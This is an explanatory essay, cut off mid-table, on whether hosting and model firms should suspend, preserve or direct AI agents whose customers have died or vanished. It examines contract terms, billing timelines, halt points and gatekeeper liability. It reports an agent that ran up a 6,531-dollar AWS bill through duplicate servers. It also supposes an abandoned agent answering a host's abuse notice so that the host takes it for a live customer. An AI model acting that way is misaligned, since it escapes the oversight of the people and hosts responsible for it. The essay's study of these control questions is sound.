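# Should cloud and compute providers control AI agents whose customers are gone?

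## What a hosting firm controls once an agent's customer is gone

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps, using software tools with little human involvement. It acts for a person or organization, called its principal, and follows the principal's instructions. Many agents run on rented computers. The firm whose computers run an agent's program or model is its host. The customer is the person or organization that holds and pays for the account with the host, and is usually also the principal. An agent that keeps running when no customer or other principal remains to instruct, check or stop it is an unsupervised agent. This can happen if there is still money to pay the host and nobody shuts the agent down.

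Once the customer is gone, the host can still switch the agent off, and under some arrangements it could change what the agent does. There is no dedicated literature on whether the law or a contract should allow or require this. Lawyers have written about cloud contracts and emergency stops, and policy researchers have written about computing firms as a point of control over AI, but most of them assume that the customer is still there.

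In an invented case, a small letting firm uses an AI agent to collect rents, take tenants' repair requests, book tradespeople and pay suppliers. The firm's two owners, who had no staff, have died, and nobody has told the bank or the agent's hosts. The agent runs on a server that costs 4 dollars a day, and its calls to an AI model at a different firm cost another 8 dollars a day. Both firms charge a business account that holds 600 dollars. Rents go into a separate account, so nothing refills this one, and at 12 dollars a day the money will last 50 days. Meanwhile, tenants still report broken boilers to the agent, and plumbers still come to fix them.

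### The parts of a running agent

The model, the part most people think of as the AI, only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, separates the model from the program around it. When a task calls for an email, the model can only write a request, and the email goes out only if the program, which holds the email account, acts on it. The program runs in a loop. It gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, receives the next step, performs it and starts again. The agent also has memory (notes and records kept between steps), credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts) and tools, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a bank's payment service.

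These parts can be kept separate. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a service that keeps the log of everything that has happened in one place, the loop in another, and the sandbox, a closed-off environment where the model's code runs, in a third. Credentials are stored in a vault outside the sandbox. If the loop crashes, the service starts a new one, which reads the log and resumes from the last event. In the company's earlier design, a failed container ended the whole session. The new design is better for customers, but it also prevents an agent without a customer from stopping in one way neglected software often does, by breaking when nobody is there to repair it.

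The program and the model usually run on different firms' servers, as Perez notes. Almost any rented machine can run the program, but a leading model needs racks of expensive specialized chips, so a few firms run such models and sell access to them. Even platforms that offer to run the whole agent leave the choice of model open. AgentCore, the agent platform from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), works with models from OpenAI, Google and others, according to AWS's *Overview* of the product. The letting firm's agent therefore has two hosts, the firm that rents out the server and the firm that runs the model (the model provider).

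### How a customer disappears

Customers can disappear in several ways, and it matters whether the hosting firm still has someone to contact. When a person dies, an executor may eventually take over the account, and when a company becomes insolvent, an administrator or liquidator may do so. Either can arrive months late and never learn that an agent exists. A dissolved company may leave no successor. When an employee resigns, the employer is still the customer but may have lost the only person who knew what the agent was for. Someone who has lost the password is still there and willing to act, but can't log in. Some customers cancel a project and forget to shut down the server.

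The only figures available are on neglect, and they are weak evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. About 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The respondents also work at organizations that still exist, so a host could in theory reach a principal for every agent they found. The survey doesn't measure how many agents have lost their principals altogether.

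The hosting firm may not notice any of these events, because customers are often silent. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, a guide to the company's rented servers, explains that AWS bills by the second for as long as a server is on, whether or not anyone connects to it.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design that includes a fictional technical standard dated 2035, makes a similar observation about agents that live on blockchains. These agents hold their own wallets, earn money by trading and buy their own computing. When the owner dies, loses the keys or is an online collective whose members lose interest, nothing on the blockchain shows the change, because the wallet still pays. The letting firm's case is similar in that respect, but its agent has only 50 days of money and a host that can stop it today, while a blockchain agent can run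 for as long as it earns, on infrastructure that nobody can shut down.

### What each kind of host can reach

The letting firm rented a bare server, which is a machine, or a share of one, on which the customer installs whatever software it likes. The host can stop, restart or delete the server from outside, but it may not be able to see what is inside. AWS says that nobody, including its most privileged staff, can log in to the underlying machines in its server system or read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. Other hosts may build their systems differently. A host with this design can halt the letting firm's agent but can't read its list of repairs, let alone tell it not to touch the payments.

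A managed agent platform runs the loop too. A talk from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, explains the difference using Anthropic's products. A customer who buys only model access must build and host the loop, while on the managed platform Anthropic operates the loop, the sandbox, the credentials, the session records and the hosting. AWS offers much the same parts, along with long-term memory, a payment service with spending limits, and a gateway where a rule can intercept each tool call before it runs. One firm then operates nearly everything that makes up the agent. Such a host could pause the agent, revoke only its access to payments, or give it new instructions. Both companies document these as controls for the customer. The claim that the host could use them itself once the customer is gone is inferred from the fact that it operates the systems.

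A firm that sells only model access holds neither the agent's program nor its credentials, but it can stop answering the agent's requests. Because the program acts on what the model returns, the firm could also steer the agent by adding its own text to each request, without ever seeing the program.

A host has the least control in colocation, where customers lease data center space and bring their own machines. Verizon, for example, resells space run by the data center company Equinix, providing room and power in a secure environment (Verizon, 2024). The host can cut the power, but it has no ready way to pause one program and leave the rest of the customer's equipment running.

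Policy researchers have already proposed using hosts to control AI systems, though for much bigger customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms supplying computing power can secure AI systems, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they run, and enforce rules by restricting access. One of its examples is disabling a system whose activity is uncontrollable, such as one that behaves like a computer worm. It notes that a provider has, at a minimum, billing information and basic data on how customers use its hardware. But the paper is about frontier AI, with workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and its definition of a compute provider excludes firms that sell access to ready-made models. The letting firm's two bills come to 4,380 dollars a year. A host can cut off a customer of that size just as easily, but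 the paper doesn't provide grounds for watching one closely.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agentic system. Different parties control them, and halting it at any one of them stops it only partially.

| Site of the halt | Who typically controls it | What the halt leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's production of new output | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions already issued |
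| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the party that puts the agent to use) | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The server on which the program runs | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere; the model stays available to other callers |
| The servers on which the model runs | Model provider | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
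| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, so installed ones go on working |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Outside effects remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

Intervening at any of the six sites does not undo the messages the agent has already sent, the orders and payments it has placed, or the records it has changed elsewhere. Perez does not present the list as exhaustive and adds another site, the channel between agents, which can also be cut. This site came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test coordinated through a shared store of software components.

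In the letting firm's case, the server host can stop more of the agent's activity than the model provider can, even though it charges less. If the model provider stops answering, the program stays up, payments already sent to the bank go through, tenants' messages pile up, and the server bill continues. Had the provider acted on the first day, 600 dollars would keep the program running without a model for 150 days. If the server host shuts down the server, the model calls stop too, because no program is left to make them, and the only remaining charge is for storage. Controlling hardware or power is too imprecise at this scale, since a rented server is often one of several on the same machine, and cutting the power to stop one customer paying 4 dollars a day would shut down the others as well.

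Perez's allocation of control also changes once the customer is gone. In Perez's allocation, the deployer controls the tool interfaces and shares control of the program's server with the cloud operator. This agent's deployer is dead, so the host alone controls the server. Control of the interfaces passes to whoever runs the service the agent connects to, such as the bank, unless a managed platform sits between the agent and that service.

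### Suspend, terminate, preserve, direct

Switching off an agent can mean suspending it, which stops it from running but keeps its data and state so that someone can restart it. AWS can suspend a rented server in two ways. A plain stop keeps the main disk but erases the working memory, while hibernation saves the working memory to disk and reloads it on restart. Both erase any temporary disks. After a plain stop, an agent can probably resume its work if it recorded each step on the main disk, but it may not be able to resume a half-finished payment run that it held in working memory.

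An agent's state is easier to keep on a managed platform. According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, an interrupt cuts off the model's response immediately, though it can take longer to apply during a tool call. Once the agent is idle, the service saves the whole sandbox, including files and installed software. A customer can also set a spending cap in advance. The session pauses when it reaches the cap, and no message restarts it until someone raises or removes the cap, so a customer who later vanishes may already have arranged the agent's suspension.

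Terminating means closing the account and, after any retention period, deleting its contents. AWS uses the word more narrowly, for deleting a single server, which nobody can then recover and whose main disk is deleted with it by default. Deletion can leave other things in place. On Anthropic's platform, memory stores and credential vaults survive the deletion of a session, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. Nor would deleting the letting firm's server close its agent's login at the bank. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between revoking and de-provisioning the digital identity an agent uses to log in to other systems. Revocation ends the active session but may leave the registration and trust relationships dormant. Only de-provisioning removes the identity and everything it entitles the agent to.

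A host can preserve an agent's records whether or not the agent keeps running. It can copy the disk while the agent runs, but it can also halt the agent in a way that leaves few records. Anthropic offers archiving, which keeps a session's history and blocks new events. Preservation costs money because AWS keeps charging for a stopped server's disks, and once the 600 dollars run out, someone else has to pay or the data will be lost. In the letting firm's case, the disk may hold the only record of which tenants have paid and which boiler is waiting for a part.

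Directing a running agent means giving it instructions or changing its goals, permissions or credentials. During a session, Anthropic's platform lets the customer add system-level instructions and, while the agent is idle, replace its tools, but not its original standing instructions or its model. Blocking only some of an agent's actions also counts as directing it, because this changes its permissions, though it may seem gentler than suspension. Suppose the letting firm had used a managed platform, and the platform blocked payments but not repair bookings. The agent would keep booking plumbers it could not pay, an arrangement its owners never made.

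### What a host may do and what it must do

A host's technical ability to perform one of these acts is separate from its authority to do so and from any duty to do so. A host with authority but no duty can suspend the letting firm's agent on the day it hears of the deaths, or keep taking its 4 dollars a day until the account is empty. A duty to act removes the second option, and the host also needs a way to find out when that duty applies. It can then be blamed for stopping an abandoned agent too late or for stopping one whose owner was on holiday. A host's authority usually comes from contract terms, while a duty to people outside the contract, such as the tenants, generally has to come from the law.

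A host's authority and duties can differ from one act to another. One can consistently hold that a host may suspend an unsupervised agent, must preserve its data for a year, may terminate the account only after that, and may never direct the agent. One can also consistently hold that a host should leave a paid-up account alone until a court or regulator orders otherwise. Such an order can be hard to carry out because, as Perez stresses, the legal authority to stop a system and the technical capacity to do it often lie with different parties. A court that wanted the letting firm's payments halted and its repairs continued could address the order to the server host, but on a bare server of AWS's design, the host would have no means of complying.

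## The view that existing contract powers are enough

On one view, hosts need no new powers over unsupervised agents and should have no new duties, because hosting contracts already cover the cases that matter. A host can cut off an account without a court order if the account attacks other computers, breaks the host's rules or falls behind on its bills. Abandoned agents that misbehave will eventually give the host one of those grounds, and the rest will stop when their money runs out. A new duty would make hosts investigate enormous numbers of small accounts to catch a few agents that were about to stop anyway.

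The contracts give good support to the claim that providers already have the authority to control these agents, but the claim that an abandoned agent will run out of money is true only if the agent earns less than it costs to run.

### What the contracts allow

The current AWS (2026) customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, lets the company suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds applies. Some apply when the customer's use may threaten the security of AWS or anyone else, harm other customers' systems, expose somebody to legal liability or be fraudulent. Others apply when the customer has seriously breached the agreement or owes money. AWS may also suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course" or become the subject of bankruptcy, liquidation or dissolution proceedings.

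That last ground could apply to the letting firm, so AWS could plausibly suspend the server on the day it heard of the owners' deaths, even with every bill paid. This is an inference from the wording, which could also be read the opposite way, since rents still come in, plumbers still turn up, and the firm looks the same from outside. The dispute would matter little in practice, because AWS can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice.

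Google Cloud (2025) gives customers more time to correct a violation. Under its terms of October 2025, Google tells a customer who has broken the acceptable use policy (the list of forbidden uses) to correct the violation, and may suspend the service if the customer has not done so within 24 hours. The policy forbids illegal activity, fraud and violating other people's legal rights, among other things. Google may suspend the service at once to protect its systems or other customers, or to comply with the law. It may also do so if it suspects that an outsider has broken into the account, or if the customer breaches a separate list of restrictions. That list also forbids breaking the acceptable use policy, so Google could probably skip the 24 hours. Google may suspend for any late payment, and like AWS it may end the contract for no reason on 30 days' notice.

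Google also does not have to wait for a customer to reply. Its notices count as received when it sends the email, so the notice period starts even if the owner is dead.

Google Cloud's terms used to include a clause, closer to AWS's, that let it terminate a customer's contract if the customer ceased business operations or entered insolvency proceedings that were not dismissed within 90 days. Google dropped that right in October 2025, according to its own summary of changes. It can still end the same customer's contract by giving a month's notice.

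Microsoft's terms for its online services have long let it suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy. It must give reasonable notice unless it believes the suspension can't wait. Microsoft lists mostly financial reasons why a subscription to Azure, its cloud business, might be disabled: expired credit, a spending limit, an overdue bill, a card over its limit, or cancellation by the account's administrator.

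These clauses let a host stop all or part of a service, but not change what a customer's agent does. AWS promises not to access or use customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Google may look at a customer's applications and data when it investigates a possible violation, and it runs automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services. This helps Google decide whether to suspend a service, but doesn't authorize it to rewrite the agent's instructions.

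Cloud contracts have begun to include clauses about AI agents, mainly at Google. Google added terms for "Agentic AI Services" in April 2025 and defined the phrase in early 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a further change in the version dated 12 October 2026. Under that version, customers may not use AI agents for high-risk activities, to avoid fees, to mine cryptocurrency without approval or for several other purposes, and a customer's promise to cover Google's costs when third parties sue now extends to breaches involving agents. AWS's *What's Changed*, its log of changes to the customer agreement, lists nothing about agents up to June 2026, but the agreement already makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorized or not. Both companies thus make the customer responsible for agents, but once the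 customer is dead or dissolved, Google can recover its legal costs only to the extent that the estate can pay them.

Defenders of the contractual approach can point to how quickly hosts can change these terms. AWS's amendments take effect when it posts them, and anyone who continues to use the service accepts them. Material changes to Google's cloud platform terms usually take effect after 30 days. ConductAtlas recorded that in September 2026 Google gave itself the right to suspend customers who pay by slow methods such as bank transfer if it reasonably thinks they may not pay, even before a payment is late. Google also gained the right to terminate immediately for a breach it considers impossible to cure. A host could therefore have a clause on unsupervised agents in force within about a month, faster than a legislature could act. Under the contract's terms, the clause would also cover abandoned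 accounts, because their agents continue to use the service.

### How hosts use these powers

Hosts seldom publicize enforcement, so a good description has to come from someone who has done it. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner who had earlier run an internet provider's abuse department, described the work in January 2021 in *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, a post on her blog, CloudPundit. The post predates today's agents and draws on her own experience, two decades of reading hosting contracts, and conversations with providers and their customers.

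How a provider responds to apparent abuse depends mostly on the kind of contract. Small customers usually accept a standard contract online by clicking a button, while larger ones may negotiate an enterprise agreement through lawyers. A provider has barely checked who its click-through customers are, so it doesn't assume they are honest. It may suspend or terminate their accounts immediately, sometimes automatically and with little explanation. With an enterprise customer, it tends to assume an accident, such as a salesperson who sent spam or a server that hackers took over. It explains the problem and often helps fix it, and it may exempt the customer from automated enforcement entirely.

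Leong writes that in both cases providers try hard to avoid terminating customers, because they would lose revenue. They want the customer to fix the violation. AWS normally acts only against the machines involved and leaves the rest of the account alone. A customer who refuses to deal with a problem, or who keeps causing new ones, can expect suspension after the warnings, and eventually termination.

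This system should work fairly well against an unsupervised agent that breaks the rules. The letting firm pays its server host $1,460 a year and would almost certainly be on a click-through contract. If its agent sent tenants so many messages that the host took them for spam, the host would write to the owners, get no answer and suspend the server. A supervised agent would be back the next day, after an apology, but the letting firm's agent would stay off because nobody is left to correct the fault. However, the agent reads the firm's mailbox, so a capable one might find the notice, cut down its messages and send a polite reply, and the host would conclude that it had a cooperative customer.

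Leong's account is less reassuring about agents with bigger budgets. A click-through customer who spends a lot and has a settled history gets more latitude, and the threshold for automatic action may rise with past spending. This makes commercial sense because a long record of paid bills is decent evidence that a business is real. But an unsupervised agent that can afford hundreds of servers can do more damage than one that rents a single machine, and its host would be slower to cut it off.

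### From a failed payment to deletion

AWS bills monthly, and more often if it suspects fraud or doubts that a customer will pay. If a charge fails, it may try any other valid payment method on the account. Once a customer breaches its payment obligations, AWS may suspend it immediately on giving notice, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so. If the debt remains 30 days after suspension, AWS may terminate immediately. AWS keeps a customer's data for 30 days after an ordinary termination, but a customer terminated for cause has no right to that period.

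Google's terms set no delay before suspension for late payment either. When Google suspends a billing account, everything attached to it stops, according to Google Cloud's guidelines. If the account stays invalid for a "protracted period", which the guidelines don't define, Google may permanently remove some resources. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though it deletes some stored files much sooner.

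Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* describes how Azure shuts down a subscription in stages. A past-due subscription still works fully. In the warned state, its resources go offline and charges stop, but the customer can still recover the resources. Disabling a subscription stops its virtual machines and makes its storage read-only. Microsoft permanently deletes the subscription after 1 to 90 days, depending on its type. Microsoft's *Resolve a past-due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, from the documentation for Azure in China, gives the period as 90 days.

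| Host | Fixed time from failed payment to suspension | From suspension to loss of data |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | None; suspension can be immediate on notice | Termination possible after 30 days, with no guaranteed retention afterwards |
| Google Cloud | None; any late payment is enough | About ten months for a suspended project; some resources of an unpaid account may go earlier |
| Azure | None; a warning stage comes first | 1 to 90 days |

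So all three hosts can stop an agent soon after a missed payment, though none commits to a date. They differ much more in how long they take to delete data. The letting firm's records of who has paid rent might last a month after suspension at AWS and most of a year at Google.

Microsoft says that after an overdue bill is paid, a subscription can take up to 24 hours to come back, and that most resources then resume automatically. A Google customer may have to restart some services by hand. An executor who paid an overdue Azure bill to recover the firm's files could therefore restart the agent without knowing it existed.

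### When the customer is bankrupt

Insolvency law can stop AWS from using its clause on failed businesses. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from collecting old debts and from taking control of the bankrupt customer's property, which courts generally take to include the customer's contracts. The Bankruptcy Code also overrides most clauses that end a contract merely because the customer is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. A host will therefore usually have to ask the bankruptcy court before cutting off a bankrupt customer. In a chapter 7 liquidation the wait may be short, because the law treats a contract as rejected if the trustee hasn't taken it over within 60 days, unless the court allows longer.

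Since 2015, the UK's Insolvency Act 1986 has explicitly protected IT supplies, including data storage, data processing and website hosting, in much the same way as water and electricity. A host can't make an administrator pay the company's old bills to keep the service on, though it can ask for a personal guarantee of the new ones. Since 2020, a wider rule has stopped most suppliers from ending a contract because a company has entered an insolvency procedure, unless the administrator or liquidator agrees or a court finds that continuing would cause the supplier hardship. The host can still act if the company fails to pay for what it uses after the procedure starts.

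Google probably lost little by deleting its insolvency clause, because the law in both countries would often have stopped it from using the clause.

These rules exist to give somebody time to rescue a business or wind it up in an orderly way. They come with a trustee, administrator or liquidator who can instruct the agent or shut it down. They don't apply to the letting firm because nobody has filed anything, so its hosts keep all their contractual powers. But if a liquidator never learns of the agent, the law restrains the host and nobody else acts.

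### How long the money lasts

An agent with no customer can run until its money is gone and its host has lost patience. If its costs and income are steady, that takes:

**survival time = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income) + grace period**

The balance is whatever the hosts can charge, and the grace period runs from the moment the money is gone until the host suspends the service. For the letting firm's agent this is 600 ÷ (12 − 0), or 50 days, plus the grace period. Income changes the result quickly:

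| Daily income (dollars) | Days until 600 dollars run out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 |
| 9 | 200 |
| 11 | 600 |
| 12 or more | No limit |

The agent could earn the twelve dollars a day it needs to cover its own costs by following an ordinary instruction that nobody had withdrawn. Suppose the owners had told it to move their commission, 10% of each rent, from the rent account into the business account every month. A flat let at 1,200 dollars a month would bring in 120 dollars, or 4 dollars a day. With three such flats, the agent could keep running indefinitely after its owners died, without needing to trade, scheme or hide.

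Other events would still stop it eventually. Cards expire, tenants move out, and a bank that learns of a death may freeze the account. The formula gives only the limit set by the balance.

That limit can also be longer than it looks, because cloud hosts usually charge after the service is used. If the letting firm's two hosts both charge every 30 days, they take 360 dollars on day 30 and leave 240. On day 60 they are owed another 360, and the agent has been running on credit for ten days. If the model provider charges first, it takes the remaining 240 dollars and the server host gets nothing. If the server host charges first, it takes 120 dollars and the model provider's charge fails. The remaining 120 dollars then cover the server host's charge on day 90, so its first failed charge comes on day 120. The program could therefore keep running on its server for up to two months after losing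 access to its model.

AWS has the right to charge any valid payment method on the account, so "balance" has to include cards that the owners may have forgotten. If both hosts could fall back on an owner's personal credit card with 5,000 dollars of unused credit, the agent would have 5,600 dollars to spend and could run for more than 15 months without income, plus the grace period.

Abandoned agents do stop running when the money runs out, but that doesn't establish when it will run out. Hosts don't publish figures on how long payments continue on abandoned accounts, so it is hard to know whether 50 days is typical or short.

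### A 6,531-dollar bill in one day

The formula treats the daily cost as fixed, but an agent that can rent its own machines can raise it. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes a case from May 2026, based on the operator's published account. A hobbyist gave an agent access to AWS, with no spending limit set, and told it to scan DN42, an experimental network that hobbyists run. The agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, for a job that a machine costing 5 to 10 dollars a month could have handled. When the deployment failed, the agent kept resubmitting the same set-up, and each attempt created more servers and other equipment. The bill reached 6,531.30 dollars in about 24 hours, mostly because of these duplicates.

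Members of the network noticed the heavy traffic and tried to stop the agent by feeding it misleading and time-wasting text, but it kept running. The operator saw the charges after about a day and shut the agent down. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

According to Cross, the operator looked at the account and shut the agent down. If the operator had died that morning, the next safeguard in the contract would have been a failed payment. AWS normally bills monthly, so that could have been weeks away, and 30 days at the same rate would have cost about $196,000. AWS has the right to charge sooner when it suspects fraud or non-payment, and it might well have noticed such unusual spending.

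Defenders of existing contracts can fairly reply that hosts have a good reason to catch runaway accounts early, because hosts bear some of the losses. At the rate in the DN42 case, the letting firm's 600 dollars would last a little over two hours, and after that the agent would be spending AWS's money. AWS gave up more than 4,600 dollars of the hobbyist's bill. Hosts can also protect themselves by contract. Google, for example, may require a customer it considers a payment risk to buy credits before using certain services, and an agent on prepaid credit can't run up a debt, however badly it behaves.

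This reply works only for harm that noticeably raises the bill. The letting firm's agent could send an eviction notice to every tenant for a few cents, without noticeably changing either host's charges.

### An agent that pays and breaks no law

The main objection to relying on contracts is that hosts have little reason to use them against an agent that pays. In the version of the letting firm with three commission-paying flats, the agent pays both hosts on time, breaks no law and bothers no other customer. Staff at a cloud company will take seriously a report that something is using their machines and won't pay, but if they act on a report that a quiet, paying account has no human behind it, the company only loses revenue and perhaps ends up in a dispute with an heir.

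Google's rules on abandoned projects give this objection some support. The company calls a project orphaned when it has no owner left, for instance because somebody has deleted all the owners' accounts. It marks orphaned projects for deletion immediately, with several exceptions, including projects with recent log activity and projects linked to a billing account. A working agent that covers its own bills would meet both of these exceptions. The letting firm's project wouldn't even count as orphaned, because its owners' accounts still exist even though the owners are gone.

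The clause on inactive projects in Google's terms is similar. Google may close a project on 30 days' notice after 60 days in which the customer hasn't opened the administration page or the project has had no network traffic, but only if the project has also incurred no fees. Microsoft also blocks and deletes inactive accounts. According to an answer on its support forum from Microsoft (2026), an organization's account is permanently deleted 20 days after being blocked. Such rules work well for clearing out accounts that take up space and bring in no revenue, but they don't affect working agents.

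Google has a procedure for checking whether a project's owners can still be reached. When someone asks for access to a project whose owners don't respond, Google's support staff write to every registered owner at every address on file. They wait at least three business days after each attempt, and up to a week in total, before declaring the project orphaned. The person asking must then prove a right to the project, for example with the approval of whoever administers the billing account. So a host can check for a missing customer in about a week. But Google starts this procedure only when someone asks to take over a project, and the letting firm's tenants have no reason to ask.

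Hosts sometimes drop paying customers, and bad publicity or pressure from a government can be enough to make them do it. So can pressure from the card companies, which nearly every online business depends on. The 30-day clauses mean that a host need not prove any wrongdoing. An agent that became notorious would probably lose its server quickly, whatever its payment record. That helps with agents people already worry about, but not with obscure ones, such as software that books a plumber for three flats, because nobody will campaign against them.

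The customer may even still exist legally. Some legal scholars argue that US law would let a limited liability company continue with no human members. If they are right, an agent could go on working for a company that pays its bills and has not entered any of the proceedings in AWS's list, and the host's records would show a customer in good standing.

The best defense of existing contracts at this point is that there may be no reason to stop such an agent. If it pays its bills, obeys the law and harms nobody, suspending it would cause the harm, by leaving tenants without heating. People already let standing payments and automatic systems keep running for a while after their owners die, and heirs or creditors sort things out afterwards. If the agent does cause harm, the host can act then, on grounds it already has.

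That defense is persuasive for short periods but weakens over time. The agent keeps spending money that now belongs to the owners' heirs or creditors, who never agreed to it. Its instructions also go out of date. If a tenant falls behind after losing a job, the owners might have accepted half the rent for a few months, but the agent can only apply the rule they left. If the safety rules for rented flats change, nobody will tell it to order the new inspection. Contractual grounds such as fraud, security risk and unpaid bills would let providers act in very few of these cases, and mostly after the damage was done.

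The disagreement is over whether the lack of a supervisor is a reason for providers to act before anything has gone wrong. Existing contracts give providers plenty of authority to act but hardly any reason to use it. That is a problem for anyone who thinks the lack of a supervisor is reason enough, but others can be fairly content with the contracts as they stand.

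## The view that the law should impose a duty on hosts

Existing contracts give hosts little reason to stop an agent that pays its bills, and supporters of a legal duty want legislators to create one. A host that knew an agent had lost its principal would have to suspend it, and a host that failed to do so would face a fine or a claim for damages. A stricter version would also cover hosts that should have known.

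The argument is that hosts should have a duty to act because they are the last party able to, even if they have done nothing wrong. On this view, the letting firm's tenants shouldn't have to depend on whether suspension suits the host's business. The theory comes from older debates about accountants, lawyers and internet providers, and the closest policy proposals concern the computing behind the largest AI models, so applying either to a small abandoned agent is an inference.

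### Four conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper

Some people can stop a wrong by refusing to help with it. An accountant who won't sign false accounts may end a fraud without having been part of it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeeper liability" for rules that penalize such people when they go on cooperating.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing a duty on gatekeepers to prevent misconduct, then applies them to the internet. The misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers are available to them. And the law must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent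 third parties.

The letting firm's agent meets only half of the condition about misconduct. No penalty will deter its dead owners, but collecting rent and booking plumbers aren't misconduct, and running an agent without a supervisor isn't generally an offense. Supporters could limit the duty to agents that are doing harm, which would mostly require hosts to use powers they already have. More ambitiously, they could make the lack of a supervisor the offense. There are precedents, such as the laws in many places that forbid drivers to leave a car unattended with its engine running, even if it never moves.

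Hosts may have their own reasons to control an abandoned agent, depending on how it behaves. The Technology Liberation Front (2012), a technology policy blog, published the abstract of a paper on how internet providers police malicious software among themselves. Providers make informal rules and punish those who break them, and the paper argues that calls for legal liability overlook this. They have good reason to cooperate, since one provider's infected customers attack another's. An agent that manages three flats causes other hosts no trouble, so they are unlikely to develop similar rules for it.

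Hosts can stop an abandoned agent more reliably than they can stop most wrongdoers. A fraudster who is cut off by one host can find another, but the letting firm's agent has no owner to move it, so it will probably stay off unless it can open and pay for accounts itself.

The cost of detection depends on whether the host must check every account or only those that somebody reports. Suppose a host has a million small accounts, 100 of which run agents whose customers are gone, and each check costs $3. Checking every account would cost $3 million, or $30,000 for each agent found, and the host would have to repeat the checks as more customers died. If the host checked only reported accounts, and one report in ten was correct, each agent found would cost $30, but the host would miss every agent that nobody reported. Legislators could reasonably consider $30 per agent acceptable and $30,000 excessive.

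Kraakman also distinguished kinds of gatekeeper, which helps to limit what the law could sensibly require of hosts. In Zittrain's simplified account, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a close, continuing relationship. A server host can be a bouncer, but it would have to be a chaperone to take over the dead owners' supervision. At 4 dollars a day, it would not have the staff or the knowledge of the letting business for that. A managed platform sees more of what its agents do, but it doesn't know the business either.

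### When the wrongdoer is beyond the law's reach

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2004, published as a book chapter in 2006), Lichtman and Posner made the best-known case for holding internet providers liable. They argued that providers should bear some responsibility when subscribers create or spread viruses and other malicious code.

They begin with cases in which such a rule would be unnecessary. Suppose a shop employs a van driver who is easy to identify and can pay for any accident. The two can settle in the employment contract who inspects the van and who pays for crashes, so it hardly matters which of them the law holds liable. It matters a good deal if the driver has no money, because a shop without liability of its own can leave the driver to face claims he can't pay, and neither has enough reason to be careful. The same problem arises when witnesses recognize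 the shop's van but nobody sees who was driving. Indirect liability is therefore worth considering when the law can't reach the wrongdoer, or when the people affected can't easily make contracts with one another.

People who write computer viruses are hard to trace and could never pay for the damage. Lichtman and Posner then ask whether the third party can detect or prevent the wrong (which they call "control"), and whether liability would usefully lead it to cut back on an activity that harms others. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for liability. A telephone company could catch crank callers by watching calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner think the loss of privacy and the interference with legitimate calls would outweigh the benefit.

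The letting firm's owners are further out of reach than any virus writer in that nobody can deter or instruct them, but their money may still be recoverable. If the agent wrongly takes 2,000 dollars from a tenant, the tenant may have a claim against the firm or the owners' estates, which could include a house. Lichtman and Posner's reasoning therefore supports requiring hosts to prevent harm better than it supports making them pay for it.

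The law could also have required owners to name a stand-in when they set up the agent. This takes a few minutes and puts the burden on the people who benefit from the agent. Some agents would still end up unsupervised, because some owners would ignore the rule and some stand-ins would die or change jobs. But the possibility of such a rule weakens the claim that the host is the only party on whom the law can put a burden.

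Contracts are unlikely to solve the problem. Tenants have no agreement with the server host and probably don't know which company it is. The owners could have paid somebody to watch the agent after their deaths, but other people would have got most of the benefit.

Lichtman and Posner imagine a provider that profiles each subscriber's normal use and looks for sudden departures from it. When it finds one, it might call the subscriber to ask about the change, or slow or cut the connection. The profile would be useless here, since the letting firm's agent behaves the same way the day after its owners die as it did the day before. Calling the owners would work better because they would not answer, but an owner on a long flight would not answer either.

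Lichtman and Posner also distrust companies that use a lack of control they chose as an excuse. AWS designed its server system so that its staff can't read a customer's memory, and a strict court might treat that as deliberate ignorance. That would be a mistake, because customers want the design for their security, and weakening it would expose all of them in order to find a few abandoned agents. The argument is stronger against a host that stops recording when customers last signed in so that it can't be blamed for failing to notice.

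### Securing, recording, verifying, enforcing

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud firms help govern AI and have legal obligations in four roles. They compare these firms to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and to banks, which watch for illegal transfers.

| Role | What it requires of the provider | Effect on the letting firm's server |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guarded premises, current firmware, firewalls, separation between customers | The host's own layers stay safe, but the firm's software goes without updates |
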